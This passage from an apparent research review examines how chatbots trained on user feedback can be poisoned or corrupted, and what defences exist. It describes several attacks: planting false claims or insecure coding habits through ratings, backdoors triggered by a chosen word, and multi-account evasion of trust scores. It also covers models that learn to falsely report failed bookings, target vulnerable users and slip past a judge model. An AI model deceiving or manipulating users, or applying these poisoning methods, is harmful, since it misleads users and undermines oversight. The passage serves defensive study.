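Ju and his co-authors also tried the soft score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and crowdworkers decided which ones were bad. The soft score found bad messages more accurately than the classifier's score for each message alone. This shows that people who send one bad message tend to send others, but it doesn't show that their thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs are unreliable.

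Xu and colleagues tested that more directly by applying per-user removal to 94,428 thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from BlenderBot 3's users. They trained reward models on different data. They then took messages that three crowdworkers had agreed were good or bad and measured how often each model matched the crowdworkers' judgment.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' reactions | 80.7% |
| Users' reactions, after per-user removal | 82.0% |
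| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% |

The gate removed about 7% of the reward model's errors, a small improvement that could be partly due to chance. If the test messages came from the 8% of crowdworker labels set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800 of them, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of at least 0.9 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that error suggests because both models were tested on the same messages.

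Better labels helped far more than removing suspicious users. On a separate validation set, a model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one trained on about 79,000 user reactions. Adding the reactions to 19,312 crowdworker labels raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%. When Xu and his co-authors added filtered reactions to the crowdworker labels, the model's accuracy at distinguishing safe messages from unsafe ones fell from 90.4% to 87.6%.

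However, crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, and they can miss faults that only the user would notice. The results may therefore understate how much a system can learn from users' reactions.

### Estimating how carefully someone chooses

A developer can estimate a user's reliability without judging any individual answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, start from products that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. They propose generating the answers with two models of different strength. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, and users who click at random should pick each model equally often. In their formula,

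$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

$\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. Chance moves these counts by around three, so 50 choices are usually enough to tell the two users apart.

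The developer can estimate $\mu$ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm then estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices and the current estimate of how attentive users are in general, updates the general estimate to fit the individual ones, and repeats both steps.

Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation of 400 users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They then trained a model with DPO on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the two answers in each choice came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

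Under this formula, carelessness and unusual needs can produce the same choices. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive but ask questions that both models answer about equally well, giving $\mu = 0.6$ and $\eta = 1$. The same choices could come from a careless user whose questions the stronger model always answers better, giving $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$. In their main experiments, Cai and Li assumed that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. A user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would then look careless.

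Reliability can also go directly into the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a parameter $\beta$ for reliability or expertise. In the usual form, $\beta$ multiplies the difference in scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)]\big)$$

At $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At $\beta = 0.25$, a label that contradicts a score lead of 2 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.16 instead of 0.88, and at $\beta = 0$ it has no effect. A negative $\beta$ reverses the rater's labels, so even someone who consistently picks the worse answer provides useful information. But people with a minority taste also consistently contradict the learned scores, so the model may reverse their sincere choices.

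Huang and colleagues, whose method weights pairs by consensus, set each rater's share of the vote to their reliability divided by the total reliability of everyone who expressed a preference. Two raters with a reliability of 0.9 each would outvote three with 0.5 each, by 55% to 45%.

### People who honestly disagree

These methods all infer a rater's reliability from agreement with a model, other raters or the expected winner. That works poorly when raters can reasonably disagree. If the majority answer to 70% of questions is "safe", someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 70% of questions. A careful rater who agrees with the majority on only 65% looks less reliable.

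Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found this problem in real data when they tested three common ways to identify spammers from their answers alone. In one dataset, 123 people had judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had described their experience of crowdwork. The creators of the datasets had already used wider quality checks to identify 19 spammers in the first and 40 in the second.

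In the crowdwork survey, none of the methods classified people more accurately than labelling nobody a spammer. In the harmful-language data, two methods did slightly better than that, but only when they removed a few people, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers' answers had a similar distribution to everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. A filter that looks for erratic raters will therefore miss them and may remove people with minority opinions instead.

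One solution is to allow more than one correct answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, as well as how often each rater answers without trying. The method treats an unusual answer as a group's opinion if members of the group give it consistently, and treats one member's answers as noise if they don't fit the group's pattern.

The NUTMEG experiment simulated 150 raters, with 20% in a minority group, and varied how often the groups disagreed. As disagreement increased, five older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's true labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of how carefully people answered correlated at 0.81 with their true carefulness, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older method. A developer using MACE could therefore mistake careful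 raters for careless ones when the two groups disagree.

NUTMEG requires a group label for each rater and enough raters from each group. Each simulated item had five ratings. If 20% of raters belonged to a minority group, about a third of items would have no minority rater, and another 41% would have only one, whose answer could be an opinion or a mistake. A chatbot developer rarely knows users' backgrounds. The developer could group users by behaviour instead, but coordinated attackers would then look like a group with its own sincere opinion.

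### How filtering changes the verdict

Removing raters can also change which judgements the model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States scored prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

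For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores}}.$$

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random selection of prompts. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict on 17 prompts differed from the verdict using all the raters. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it differed on 11.

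The 18.6% figure may combine these two counts. If 17 prompts were 18.6% of the total, the total would be only about 91, whereas 28 prompts would imply about 150. With 150 prompts, keeping only the consistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unreliable ratings bias the data towards permissiveness. However, their measure also penalises some careful judgements, so consistency alone can't establish that the stricter verdicts are correct. For example, a rater who gives every privacy prompt 20 and every violence prompt 90 has an inconsistency of zero, while a rater who separates mild from serious prompts within each theme has a higher inconsistency, even if those scores reflect closer reading.

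Some ratings do seem to reflect no real opinion. In another dataset, the researchers found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. In their own judgment, 57% of these cases involved content on which nobody would have a stable preference.

Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters probably doesn't amount to removing one demographic group. But it can still remove a point of view, as the 13-point difference shows. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models. *PluriHarms* instead treats disagreement as information. In its evaluation, predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate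 than predictions of a consensus.

### New accounts, multiple accounts and reputation

User-level gates need a history, which new accounts don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend measuring each rater's consistency with at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which should make up 5% to 8% of the work. A rater would have to complete roughly 190 to 400 items. Paid raters can do this, but a chatbot's users choose their own questions, so the developer can't require them to answer the same question twice, as Cai and Li point out.

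BlenderBot 3's users left only about 2.5 reactions per conversation, even in conversations with feedback. In the invented example, rejecting users based on three labels instead of ten raises the share of honest users rejected from 0.14% to 6%.

The standard statistical remedy is shrinkage, which starts each person at the population average and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. *PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage to adjust a reward model to individual raters. A simple version for trust is

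$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{number of agreements} + 0.85k}{\text{number of ratings} + k},$$

where 0.85 is the average rate of agreement with the checker and $k$ sets how slowly the estimate moves. With $k = 10$, a new user whose only rating contradicts the checker still has a trust of 77%. After ten contradictory ratings and no others, it falls to 43%.

An attacker can avoid that drop by opening more accounts. Ten false ratings would leave a single account with a trust of 43%, but spreading them across ten accounts would leave each at 77%. The gate then has no more information than one that judges each rating separately. *PEBS* relies on stable identifiers for raters, and every method in this section needs some way to link one person's ratings. The developer could give new accounts less trust at first, but this would also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. Links between accounts,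 such as shared devices or payment details, could help because they don't depend on the ratings.

None of these experiments simulates one person coordinating several accounts, so they don't show how well user-level gates would withstand this. A single user can also sometimes poison a model without multiple accounts.

Attackers can also protect their reputation by rating truthfully most of the time. In the invented example, the rule catches 87% of trolls who reverse 80% of their labels, but only 11% of those who reverse 30%. Cai and Li suggest awarding credit points or badges for attentive feedback. This might encourage careful ratings, but it would show attackers which accounts the system trusts. Their method measures attention by how often someone picks the stronger model, so users could earn badges by learning to recognise that model's style.

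A user's reputation may also not carry over from one subject to another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. A user who rates recipes carefully may have no settled opinion on medical advice, so a single trust score would give their ratings of medical advice too much weight.

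## Experiments with manipulation by users and by models

The user-level gates caught many of SafetyMix's trolls because the trolls gave wrong labels. An attacker can also plant a falsehood with approvals that look deserved, by asking the model for a false statement and clicking thumbs-up when it supplies one. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model this way.

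Models can also manipulate users. A model trained on users' approval can learn to flatter or deceive the people whose approval is easiest to win, and those people's ratings will be sincere.

### Planting a claim with ratings alone

In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker, like any other user, can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker therefore needs prompts that produce the false claim some of the time, since there is nothing to approve if the model never makes the claim, and approval changes little if it always does. GPT-5 gave the planted statement in 43% of attempts, and two 7-billion-parameter models gave it in 47% and 68%, so this step isn't very difficult.

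The researchers then simulated a round of training. They mixed 200 examples from the attacker with 1,800 from UltraFeedback, which stood in for ordinary users' feedback, and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the mix. The planted claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. Each test question offered two answers, one repeating the claim and one truthful. The model picked the claim 5% of the time before training. After training, it picked the claim 51% of the time with a simple version of the attack and 65% with a stronger one. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%.

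Random guessing would score 50% on these questions, so the simple attack removed the model's preference for the truthful answer without creating one for the false answer. The stronger attack produced a modest preference for the false answer. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model picked the false answer 97% of the time.

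False financial headlines were easier to plant. The model chose them in 34% of questions before the attack and 81% afterwards. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high starting rate to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is vague.

### Adding ordinary feedback

Even a large volume of honest feedback may not stop one attacker. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hillel and colleagues kept 1,000 poisoned examples in the training data and raised the number of ordinary ones from 2,000 to 10,000. The attacker's share of the data fell from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%.

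The later version gives a ratio of 1 to 100 for the 73% result, which would mean 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The two versions therefore differ by a factor of ten in how many ratings the attacker needed. The later version also reports that 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples do little to counter the attack because they concern other subjects. Every poisoned example pushes the model towards the same claim, while a rating of a bread recipe pushes it in an unrelated direction. In the influence formula, the gradient of the recipe rating is almost at right angles to the gradient of the planted claim, so their product is close to zero. A few hundred honest ratings of answers about the same subject could do more to counter the attack than 10,000 ratings of everything else, but no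 such ratings exist when the subject is an invented animal.

Hillel and colleagues link their result to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which they say found that an attack's success depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share. If so, a product doesn't become safer just because it has more honest users.

Training on a random sample of user feedback can make a learning system safer from manipulation. Suppose a product collects a million ratings, 1,000 of them malicious, and the developer draws 10,000 at random for training. On average, the sample will contain only ten malicious ratings. Sampling helps because it reduces the number of malicious examples, whereas adding clean data reduces only their share. The benefit disappears if the developer's selection rules favour the attacker's examples.

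### Choosing a claim and writing it

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation, where a user who asks what a wag is doesn't give the model two answers to choose from. The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, also tested the model with open questions and used GPT-4o to check the answers for the planted content. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, a result that would have required 5,000 ratings from an attacker.

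The result was different when the researchers rewarded insecure code, in this case programs that skip a check on the identity of the server they connect to. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote code with this fault in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new fact. If they are right, hostile feedback poses a greater danger by encouraging bad habits, such as writing careless code, than by teaching the model invented facts.

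*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. The researchers trained two models with DPO on conversation data in which 10% of the preference pairs rewarded a negative attitude to AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they expressed the attitude less reliably when answering new prompts. The attacker in this experiment could write both responses in each pair, so an ordinary user would probably achieve less.

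The training method may also matter. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on the invented animal with DPO, they reported 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. They call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% with KTO. A developer who has only ratings of single answers can't simply switch to DPO for protection, because DPO trains on comparisons between answers.

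All these results come from small open models and a simulated log of feedback. In the main tests, the attacker supplied a tenth of the training data. In a large product, that would be an enormous number of ratings unless the developer trained on a small or badly chosen sample. Commercial pipelines also contain filters that the researchers couldn't examine. The experiments show that ratings alone can change more than a model's style, but not how many ratings an attacker would need to change a commercial chatbot.

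### Which gates might catch a planted claim

Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences. Still, the way the attack works suggests which gates would miss it.

A gate that looks for wrong labels would catch little of this attack, because the attacker's approval is accurate in context. The attacker asked for a statement and the model supplied it, so an LLM judge that reads the whole conversation could reasonably agree with the thumbs-up. For the same reason, the attacker could keep a good trust score. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who reverse preference labels, but a correction for reversed labels would not change an accurate approval. The attacker's thumbs-downs are easier to question, since the truthful answers the attacker rejects also followed the instructions.

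Filters that favour prompts with mixed results could strengthen the attack, which depends on such prompts. A safety filter would not flag a sentence about an animal, because nothing in it is offensive. Scores on a general benchmark at the release stage would hardly change.

A better check would show the reviewer the answer without the request that produced it. A reviewer who sees only "the S&P 500 fell 9% today" and can look up the index will easily see that the statement is false. But users have good reasons to ask for false statements, for example in fiction, jokes and practice quizzes. The developer could still use approvals of such answers to teach the model to follow instructions, while keeping them out of the data that teaches it facts. An invented animal is harder to check than a share index, because a reviewer who finds no record of a wag can't tell whether it is made up or just too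 new to have a record, like a product launched last week.

Volume is another clue to an attack, because two hundred approvals on one obscure subject from one account should stand out. If the developer accepted at most five ratings per account on any subject, the attacker would need 40 accounts to reach 200. Removing near-duplicate prompts, as Meta does with its character product, should also help. But Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording didn't weaken the attack, so the filter would have to recognise prompts with the same purpose even when their wording differs.

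The developer can also use the feedback log to decide what to test before release. If a handful of accounts supplied most of the approvals on a subject, the developer should ask the old and new models ordinary questions about it and find out why any answers changed. This test could find a planted claim that a general benchmark misses, but only if the pipeline records which accounts gave feedback on which subjects.

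### Poisoned prompts without ratings

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model without rating any answers if the developer uses people's prompts in reinforcement learning. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who contributes only prompts. The attacker looks for prompts that contain a chosen trigger word and lead to toxic answers that the reward model still scores highly. Training then reinforces those answers and links them to the trigger word.

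Chen and colleagues made 1% of the training prompts malicious and measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They prepared the malicious prompts in two ways, by selecting from existing prompts and by optimising new ones. The table shows results for Llama-2 7B.

| Malicious prompts | Toxicity without the trigger word | Toxicity with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0.079 | 0.074 |
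| 1%, selected | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| 1%, optimised | 0.078 | 0.254 |

With the optimised prompts, answers to requests containing the trigger word were more than three times as toxic as answers to other requests. Answers to those other requests were about as toxic as before training, so a test without the trigger word would have missed the change.

The attack can work with few prompts, but its results vary too much to support a precise estimate of its effect. If the malicious prompts were responsible for the whole increase, more of them should have raised toxicity further. Toxicity on the trigger word was instead 0.179 with 5% optimised prompts and 0.217 with 50%, both below the result with 1%. In one test on a much smaller model, toxicity on the trigger word was lower after training with the selected prompts (0.173) than after training on clean prompts (0.222).

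A gate on ratings can't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't submit any ratings. The developer would have to inspect the prompts or check the answers separately for toxicity before training on them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on how well the reward model recognises toxic text. They also found that a poisoned model was less toxic when it was trained for fewer rounds on each batch of answers, though this may leave it less well trained in other ways.

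### Training a model on simulated approval

The attacks above are all deliberate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when nobody intends to corrupt the model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, to please simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with conversations from the updated model.

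They chose four situations in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one:

- A user asks a therapy chatbot for support with a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure.
- A user asks whether to try something risky, and a pleasant first experience improves their later ratings.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

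When every simulated user rewarded such answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habit. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice task, the model left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In the political task, it agreed with extreme opinions. The same pattern appeared in three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

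The users gave these ratings honestly. Someone who believes that a flight is booked has reason to be satisfied, and someone who wants permission to gamble may be grateful to get it. A gate that measures honesty or care would pass both ratings. The developer has to ask whether the answer was good for the user, which can't be determined from the rating.

### How a model can target 2% of users

Most people who discuss an addiction with a chatbot probably don't want it encouraged, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and other users, who rewarded sound advice. A short profile at the start of each conversation described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that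 group while giving the others appropriate advice.

A simple formula explains why such a small group can matter. If a fraction $p$ of users is vulnerable, the average reward is

$$R = (1-p)\,R_{\text{others}} + p\,R_{\text{vulnerable}}.$$

If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harmful habits would please 2% of users and displease 98%, so training would discourage it. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise $R_{\text{vulnerable}}$ without lowering $R_{\text{others}}$. A smaller $p$ reduces the gain, but the policy with the highest reward still targets vulnerable users.

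The way developers collect feedback can also give a small group of users outsized influence. In this experiment, only the top-rated 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-ups. If vulnerable users were 2% of the population and all of their conversations were in that group, they would supply 32% of the positive examples. Real products may have a similar bias, since people with strong reactions are more likely to give feedback.

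When a model can't identify vulnerable users with certainty, the expected rating of a harmful answer depends on how likely the user is to be vulnerable and on the size of the possible gain and loss. In an invented example, a harmful answer raises a vulnerable user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 5, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue that is 50 times as common among them as among others raises that probability to just over 50%. Without a clue that strong, the harmful answer lowers the rating on average.

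A model may still be able to identify vulnerable users from what they write when it has no profile of them. Williams and colleagues removed the profiles in further tests where half the users were vulnerable. When the difference between the groups was subtle, the model had trouble distinguishing them based on one message but could do so after two turns of conversation. When both groups began with identical messages, the model acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The researchers expect these proportions to change with the share of vulnerable users.

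The clue doesn't need to relate to vulnerability. In another test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. A developer who removed every reference to age, health or personality could still overlook a clue like favourite colour.

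Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions.

### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are vulnerable. Before training, the vulnerable users give an average rating of 4 and everyone else gives an average of 7. After training, the vulnerable users' average rises to 9 because the chatbot now encourages their habits, and the other users' ratings don't change.

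| | Vulnerable users | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Average rating before | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Average rating after | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

The overall average has gone up slightly, so an A/B test based on ratings would favour the new model. A breakdown by user would show that the whole improvement came from 2% of users, but it would look as if the chatbot had become much better at helping them.

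Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal the harm either. If 2% of users are vulnerable, every user has one conversation, and the model acts harmfully in 90% of those with vulnerable users, then 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations has about a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Standard benchmarks also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tested their models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and for toxic language. Training often left these scores unchanged, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. When 2% did, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original. The benchmarks contained nothing resembling a vulnerable user asking for encouragement, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

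The harmful behaviour extended beyond the situations used in training. For instance, the model trained to give risky advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. A developer can therefore look for these behaviours in related tasks, but has to test for them specifically.

One such test would send the same request with two different user profiles and compare the answers. When Williams and colleagues did this to demonstrate targeting, the trained model gave harmful encouragement to one version of a user and sound advice to the other. The test works if the developer changes the detail the model has learned to use. For example, changing a user's age would have revealed nothing about the model that responded to favourite colours.

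A developer also cannot rely on the model's explanation of its answers. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who trusted it might approve the answer.

### Vetoes by a second model

The obvious remedy is to check each conversation independently of the user before training on it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto conversations it classified as harmful. They tried four versions. One used a general instruction to look for harm, another used a written set of principles, a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, and a fourth used vetoed answers as negative examples instead of discarding them.

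The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining them didn't always give the advantages of each. The judge also rejected a large share of conversations in most tasks, so a developer using this protection would lose a lot of feedback.

The booking task shows that a veto can replace one form of manipulation with another. The judge detected false claims that a booking had succeeded, and training no longer produced them. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge missed much of this behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the failure was deceptive.

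The invented numbers below illustrate why this happens. The assistant gives each kind of answer in 100 conversations, and the developer trains on the answers that users approve and the judge doesn't veto.

| Answer | Approved by users | Share that passes the veto | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the booking failed | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 90 | 2% | 2 |
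| Talks the user out of booking | 60 | 80% | 48 |

The veto changes the most common answer among the positive examples from the false claim to the attempt to talk the user out of booking. It removes 88 false claims but only 12 of these attempts, and the honest answer is still much less common because users dislike it. As training continues, the model will favour answers that users like and the judge rarely vetoes, so the kinds of manipulation the judge misses will matter more with each round.

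Even with an accurate judge, the model learned harmful behaviour in the therapy and political tasks from conversations that passed the veto, although these were much less harmful than its typical output. Williams and colleagues conclude that it learned from borderline cases, which the judge considered harmless but which tended toward the same behaviour as the worst answers. A stricter threshold would remove more of these cases, but also more of the useful feedback.

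The judge was more useful as a test of the finished model, although it remained unreliable on subtle steering. It could recognise the overt encouragement in the therapy task and the extreme agreement in the political one if it saw conversations like those used in training. Outside evaluators don't usually have such conversations, so the developer would have to run the test.

### Adding safety examples

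Williams and colleagues also mixed established safety data, from Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy task remained common even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. This may happen for the same reason that ordinary feedback does not dilute a planted claim. The safety examples teach the model to refuse other people's harmful requests, but few are likely to show a dependent user asking for permission to gamble.

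The additional data did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked. Examples of vulnerable users receiving good advice might do better than general safety data, but the developer would first have to know that this situation was a problem.

A developer could also stop training on ratings from users who seem vulnerable. This would remove the reward for exploiting them, but the developer would have to identify vulnerable people and would lose their legitimate complaints. Giving all user ratings a low weight avoids singling anyone out, but it also weakens useful feedback, and Williams and colleagues didn't test whether it prevents models from targeting vulnerable users.

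### How far the simulations apply

The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. A small language model supplied most of the ratings, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices led to good experiences more reliably than they do in real life. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They didn't run the experiment on real people, partly because exposing them to the harmful answers would have been unethical.

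The experiments with 2% of users partly answer this objection, because the result requires only a small group of users who consistently reward harmful answers and whom the model can recognise. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones, and the clues they give may be weaker than a profile that describes someone as gullible. Either difference would make targeting harder to learn.

Some evidence from real products is consistent with this, including OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These few cases can't show that the training was responsible, since those platforms may also have attracted more vulnerable users or had weaker safeguards.

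### Comparing each update with the released model

Another kind of defence examines how the model changes instead of examining the feedback. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes one for models that developers continue to train after release. The developer collects harmful requests and records how the released model refuses them. During later training, the defence measures how likely the model is to give the same refusals and checks whether a proposed update would weaken them.

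The comparison is always with the released model, not the previous step. This matters when damage accumulates slowly. If each update made a refusal 1% less likely, comparing with the previous step would never show more than a 1% change, but after 50 updates the refusal would be about 40% less likely than at release.

The same idea could help a company that repeatedly trains on user feedback, although the method was designed for a different threat. It would detect the targeting in the therapy experiment only if the recorded requests included users with the traits that the model had learned to exploit. It would miss a planted claim about a wag, because a question about an animal isn't a harmful request and the released model would not be expected to refuse it.

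## Studies of real conversations and what they can teach a model

Simulated users give clearer feedback than real ones, so experiments with simulated users may overstate how much a released model can learn. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had a language model assess the first piece of feedback in about 14,000 real conversations and 800 simulated ones. The model counted feedback as fully usable if it concerned the response, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. This was true of 97% of the simulated feedback but only 50% of the real feedback.

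Researchers disagree about whether natural feedback is worth training on. Liu and colleagues found that it is a noisy training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that it is useful and that the usual ways of evaluating it are at fault.

### What users praise and complain about

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. The prompts that led to praise were better written than average in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS, where many were attempts to get the model to do something harmful. A developer who trained on praised answers could therefore get good examples from one product and bad examples from another.

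Complaints looked more useful. Most were about the answer itself, rather than a refusal to give one. Fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and the rate was about the same for responses that drew complaints, praise or neither. If users had mostly complained about refusals, training on complaints would have taught a model to refuse less.

Finding the complaints is difficult. The language model missed about two thirds of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback either. Two of the researchers labeled messages with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which type it was, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

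### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the wording of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that the user complained. From each collection, they took 1,000 exchanges in which the detector had found negative feedback. A stronger model than the original one then answered each request twice, once seeing only the request and once revising the original answer after seeing the complaint. A reward model compared the results, sometimes with the complaint and sometimes without it. The table shows how often the first answer in each comparison won on the LMSYS data.

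| Comparison | Complaint shown to the reward model | Complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model from scratch vs original answer | 81% | 86% |
| Stronger model's revision vs original answer | 89% | 61% |
| Stronger model's revision vs its answer from scratch | 48% | 19% |
| Original model's next reply vs its first answer | 58% | 25% |

The answers the stronger model wrote from scratch beat the original answers in 88% of randomly chosen exchanges and 86% of exchanges with complaints, so answers that drew complaints weren't unusually easy to improve.

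How the revision compares with the answer written from scratch depends heavily on how much of the conversation the reward model is given. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. A reward model given only the first request has little basis for scoring the labeled chart higher. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the revision's win rate rose from 19% to 48%, which is still only about level with an answer written without the complaint. The revision started from a weaker model's answer, so it may have kept some of that answer's faults.

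Liu and colleagues also trained models with this feedback. Using the content of complaints improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. They found that simply reinforcing praised responses and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

### Checking whether the problem was fixed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared revisions written with and without feedback, but they asked both whether each revision fixed the problem and which was better overall.

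The researchers used deliberately introduced errors so that they would know what was wrong with each answer. They took 500 difficult prompts about subjects such as programming, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by reversing a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account instead. The same model also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might send. Human reviewers checked 64 of the faulty answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

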